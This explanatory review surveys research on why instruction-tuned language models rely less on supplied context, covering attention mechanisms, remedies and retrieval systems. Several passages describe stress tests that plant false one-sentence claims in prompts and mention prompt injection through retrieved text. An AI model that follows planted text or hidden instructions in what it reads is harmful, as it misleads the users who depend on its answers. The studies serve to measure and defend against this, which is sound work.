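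The analysis builds on *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024), in which Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan showed that fine-tuning on facts the model knows poorly can draw attention away from the subject and so suppress stored knowledge, while well-known facts counteract this. Attention to the subject helps recall, so training on well-known facts may improve a model's recall but also weaken its reliance on context.

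### How far the proof reaches

The proof covers a much simpler case than the experiments. The model has a single attention head and starts with equal attention on context and subject, and its value weights stay frozen in the main result. Training consists of two updates, each computed from the whole dataset, whereas the experiments used hundreds or thousands of updates from small batches. The proof also requires that, for a memorised fact, the subject alone give the correct answer more than twice the probability that the context alone does. The supports of 3 and 5 don't meet this condition, so the table illustrates the mechanism but isn't an instance of the theorem.

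The learning rate is a more serious limitation. The paper proves only that some learning rate produces the reversal, and the equations in its appendix imply that this rate must grow with the number of examples. After the first update, the log-odds of attending to the context are higher for context-critical examples than for the others by

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\,(P_1-P_2)$$

where η is the learning rate, n the number of examples, and P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> the initial pushes from a context-critical and a non-context-critical example. The difference shrinks as n grows because nearly all of the update is common to every example, and each example has only a small extra influence on its own attention. The reversal needs a difference of a certain size, so doubling the dataset roughly doubles the learning rate required.

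With the supports used above and 1,000 examples, the first update would have to be so large that nearly all attention went to the context in every example. The second update would then reverse direction, consistent with the theorem, but the change would be far too small to notice. The proof therefore doesn't explain a fall from 60% to 35%. Many small updates, or changes in the value weights, might produce a fall of that size, but the theorem doesn't cover either.

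In a real model, attention on the context, averaged over all layers, first rose and then fell during tuning on Alpaca, which fits the general account. Goyal and colleagues present this only as a correlation. In a deep network, information from the context spreads to other positions early on, so later layers can use it while attending to the words of the question.

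## Remedies, later tests and when a model should follow its context

If training examples that a model can answer from memory cause the fall in context reliance, removing them should help, but Goyal and colleagues point out that this is often impractical. Many instruction datasets put the question and its context in one block of text, so a developer can't easily hide the context to see whether the model needs it. The team instead tried two remedies that follow from their theory, and both worked only on some tests.

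### Counterfactual examples and frozen weights

One remedy adds counterfactual training examples, whose context contradicts the model's memory and whose correct response follows the context. For example, a passage might name Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand, and the model has to answer "Chiang Mai", so relying on memory increases the loss. In the previous section's worked example, the context would now give the correct answer a support of 3, and the subject would give the memorised, wrong answer a support of 5. At the start of training, such an example pushes attention towards the context by 1.08, while a non-context-critical example pushes it the other way by only 0.13. In principle, a few counterfactual examples could offset many ordinary ones.

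In practice the benefit was narrow. Goyal and colleagues took question-answering passages, replaced the right name with a wrong one, and added these passages to Alpaca in an amount equal to 10% of its size. Context reliance improved markedly on the altered biographies, which also contain swapped names, but not at all on the famous quotations. Accuracy on SQuAD, the reading-comprehension benchmark, dropped from 76% to 62%. For TULU, a much larger dataset, the added examples amounted to only 1% of its size. Context reliance still declined, and SQuAD accuracy hardly changed.

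The SQuAD result is surprising because a model that had learned to follow the passage should have done well. The team's explanation is that SQuAD's passages agree with the facts, while the added examples discourage factual answers. If so, the model partly learned to avoid whatever answer it remembered, which works on every added example but fails whenever a passage is true.

The other remedy trains only the query and key weights, which determine where attention goes. It freezes the rest, including the value weights, which can store new facts during tuning. This made the model rely more on context for the invented world facts, but not for the biographies or quotations. It can lower scores on standard benchmarks, since the model has fewer weights to learn the task with.

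### An ability hidden by the chat format

In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues tested retrieval, a simpler task than handling a knowledge conflict. They inserted a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park into a long, unrelated text and asked models to retrieve it. They tested eight open models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, before and after instruction tuning, using 20 text lengths and 20 positions for the sentence. Most models did worse after tuning.

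Much of the loss disappeared when the team removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Some tuned models then did better than their untuned versions. Since the weights are the same with and without the markers, tuning can't have erased the ability to find the sentence. It seems instead to have taught the models to rely less on text marked as the user's.

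Attention measurements support this. In the part of the network the team examined, adding the markers shifted attention from the user's text to the assistant's. Manually increasing attention to the user's text recovered some of the lost recall. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, recall of the planted sentence's keywords rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template. The intervention also slightly lowered the model's score on DROP, a benchmark that requires counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage.

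Wang and colleagues trace the bias to training examples whose responses hardly depend on what the user wrote, which is close to the cause that Goyal and colleagues identified by a different method. But the remedy from Wang and colleagues keeps every example in the data. The developer uses an instruction-tuned model to score each training response by how much attention goes to the user's text, then adds a special indicator token to the instructions with high scores. Only 10% to 23% of instructions qualified in the three datasets tested. After training, a user can add the token to any question that the model should answer from the context.

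The team tried this on nine combinations of model and dataset, using models with up to eight billion weights. SQuAD scores rose in all nine, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. On the planted-sentence test, recall rose most for Llama-2-7B tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, from 34% to 70%. However, the same model's rating for general helpfulness fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of ten on MT-Bench, which is graded by another AI model. Ratings fell in three of the nine combinations. Wang and colleagues suggest that when few examples carry the token, the model also learns to associate it with the style of those examples. The evaluation added the token to every question, including those with no context, so using it selectively might avoid some of this drop.

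### Comparing models before and after tuning

In September 2026, *Rewired or Gated?* compared three small base models, which had only been pretrained, with their instruction-tuned versions. One type of prompt states a false claim in a single sentence, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeats the start of the sentence for the model to complete. Another makes the same claim in a coherent passage with supporting details, such as a career in the NBA. The table shows how often the models followed the false claim, in per cent.

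| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

The prompts contained no chat template, so the drop under a one-sentence claim is a different effect from the one Wang and colleagues found. In both studies, though, tuning left the underlying mechanism in place. In *Rewired or Gated?*, largely the same attention heads determined whether the model used context or memory before and after tuning. Disabling the five heads that most favoured the context reduced context reliance by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 points in the tuned ones. Disabling five random heads from the same layers made almost no difference on average.

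*Rewired or Gated?* interprets the drop as justified doubt, since a bare assertion is poor evidence against a well-known fact and a detailed passage is better evidence. But copying could also explain the drop. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that putting a sentence in a prompt makes a model more likely to produce that sentence, even if it is false. A base model that completes the sentence about Messi with "basketball" may be copying, and tuning may have reduced the copying. The longer passages also repeat the false answer three to five times, which may itself make models more likely to follow them. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that repeating a passage strengthened models' reliance on it at least as much as adding an explanation.

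A broader study from July 2026, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026), found mostly similar results. It phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and analysed 16 models. Most tuned models followed the claims no more often than their base versions, and several followed them much less often. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its tuned version followed them 18.1% more often. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the claims less often than smaller ones, but the tuned Qwen3 models followed most kinds of claim at a high rate regardless of size.

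Some of these results fit the idea of justified doubt. Claims attributed to a reference work were among the most persuasive, and those attributed to somebody's brother were among the least. But claims phrased as if for a small child were also unusually persuasive, even though a childish tone is no evidence that a claim is true.

Both 2026 studies compare finished models, so neither tests whether context reliance rises and then falls during training. When Goyal and colleagues tuned Llama2-7B on TULU, context reliance was slightly higher at the end of training than at the start, whereas most of the finished models in the 2026 studies relied on context less than their base versions did. Differences in training may explain part of this contrast. Developers usually follow instruction tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer, but Goyal and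 colleagues did not.

Doubt about bare assertions also cannot explain the original fall, which occurred with coherent passages too, such as the one about Herat. Both findings may hold because the test passages differed in difficulty. Goyal and colleagues varied the position of the answers because they had found earlier test passages too easy, as the answer was usually near the beginning. If a passage repeats its answer several times, even a model that has become worse at using context may still get nearly every question right.

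### Fault or justified doubt?

Researchers disagree about whether lower context reliance is a problem. Those who think it is argue that users supply documents because a model's memory may be wrong or out of date. A model that falls back on memory ignores corrections and, as Goyal and colleagues found, may ignore even an explicit request to answer from the context. The quotation and planted-sentence tests are good evidence for this view, since neither contains a false claim that the model would have reason to doubt.

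On the other view, a model that has learned which sport Messi plays should not change its answer because of an unsupported sentence about basketball. Keeping its answer may also protect it against attackers who insert a short false statement into its input. But the tests use only false claims, so they can't show how far this argument applies.

 

None of these experiments included true claims newer than the model's training data. A model cannot tell from a single sentence whether a capital has really moved or someone has made the move up. A model that rejects short false claims will therefore probably reject short true updates. *Rewired or Gated?* acknowledges that the tuned models' doubt is useful against one-line attacks but harmful when a legitimate update is brief.

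Sun and colleagues argue that the right behaviour depends on the task, and tested this by giving models the same conflict with different instructions. When GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, had to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. When it had to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradictions than on passages that agreed with its knowledge.

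GPT-5.2 thus used the passage when it should have ignored it, and used its memory when it should have followed the passage. Making such a model rely more on context in general would reduce the second kind of error but increase the first. Goyal and colleagues also hold that the best balance varies with the application, and they suggest that their analysis could help developers steer a model in either direction.

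*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* compared two copies of each of three base models, tuned on the same 29,000 examples, one with relevant passages and one without. When the test questions came with passages, the copies trained with context scored 5.5 points higher on average. On questions whose passages contradicted common knowledge, the gain was 12 to 21 points. But when the questions came without passages, the copies trained with context did worse than those trained without it.

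Training on an equal mix of the two kinds of example gave the best balance in a single model, with an average score of 55.6%. Using two models, and choosing between them by whether the question came with a passage, gave 56.7%. The gain is small for the extra work of maintaining a second model, although a version with lightweight LoRA add-ons showed a similar pattern.

These results don't contradict the fall in context reliance that Goyal and colleagues observed on SQuAD, where every example has a passage. A model trained with context can end up relying on it more than one trained without it, even if that reliance peaked earlier in training.

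### Systems that answer from retrieved documents

The question matters most for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the model's prompt. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 59% when the retrieved text included irrelevant passages, and to 56% when the text contradicted the model's memory.

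That paper's remedy, ProbeRAG, splits the documents into single statements and discards those least related to the question. A small classifier then uses the model's internal activity to detect which remaining statements conflict with its memory. The system marks these statements, and further training increases the model's attention to them. On a set of questions with altered documents, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 49.0% to 91.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. SQuAD results also rose, from 46.0% to 53.3%, so the method avoided the loss that counterfactual examples had caused on Alpaca.

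The test with altered documents counts an answer as correct if it follows the document, so a system that repeats a planted falsehood would score well. For many uses, the classifier may be the more valuable part, because a system that can detect a conflict could show the user both answers with their sources instead of silently choosing one.

Instructions can also change which source a model follows. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When a prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the models to use their own knowledge, these rates dropped to 7.6%, 6.1% and 11.8% on a subset of 100 questions. The instruction worked less well on Llama 4 Maverick, which still followed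 the false sentence 51% of the time, and on DeepSeek V3, which did so 71% of the time.

Without any document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many of these cases the model had no correct answer for the false sentence to contradict. But Claude and GPT-5.5 also followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time for the best-known third of the subjects. The small tuned models did the opposite with one-sentence claims, perhaps because an unfinished sentence looks less like information from a user than a statement followed by a question does. The instruction worked in this test, but it might not work with longer documents. GPT-5.2 had a similar instruction in the tests by Sun and colleagues, and plausible passages still misled it.

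For people who build retrieval systems, these findings favour telling the model which source to follow and giving it the supporting passage rather than a bare fact. They also favour testing with documents that contradict the model's memory, since scores on ordinary reading-comprehension tests can rise even as the model relies less on its context. Developers still need to decide which documents to trust before the model sees them. Sun and colleagues warn that greater reliance on context can make a model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text the model reads.

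The same problem arises when another model checks the answers. In one case described by Sun and colleagues, a passage said that most toothaches can be treated at home and recommended motor oil as a remedy. The answer repeated the passage faithfully and matched the expected "yes", but GPT-4o, as the judge, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Over 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the human graders.

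Only Goyal and colleagues tracked context reliance in knowledge conflicts throughout instruction tuning, and their models had about seven billion weights. The studies of larger commercial models tested them only after training, and outside researchers can't compare those models before and after instruction tuning because the companies don't release the base versions. These studies also did not test the newest models available in December 2026, so they don't show whether context reliance rises and then falls during the training of the largest current systems.
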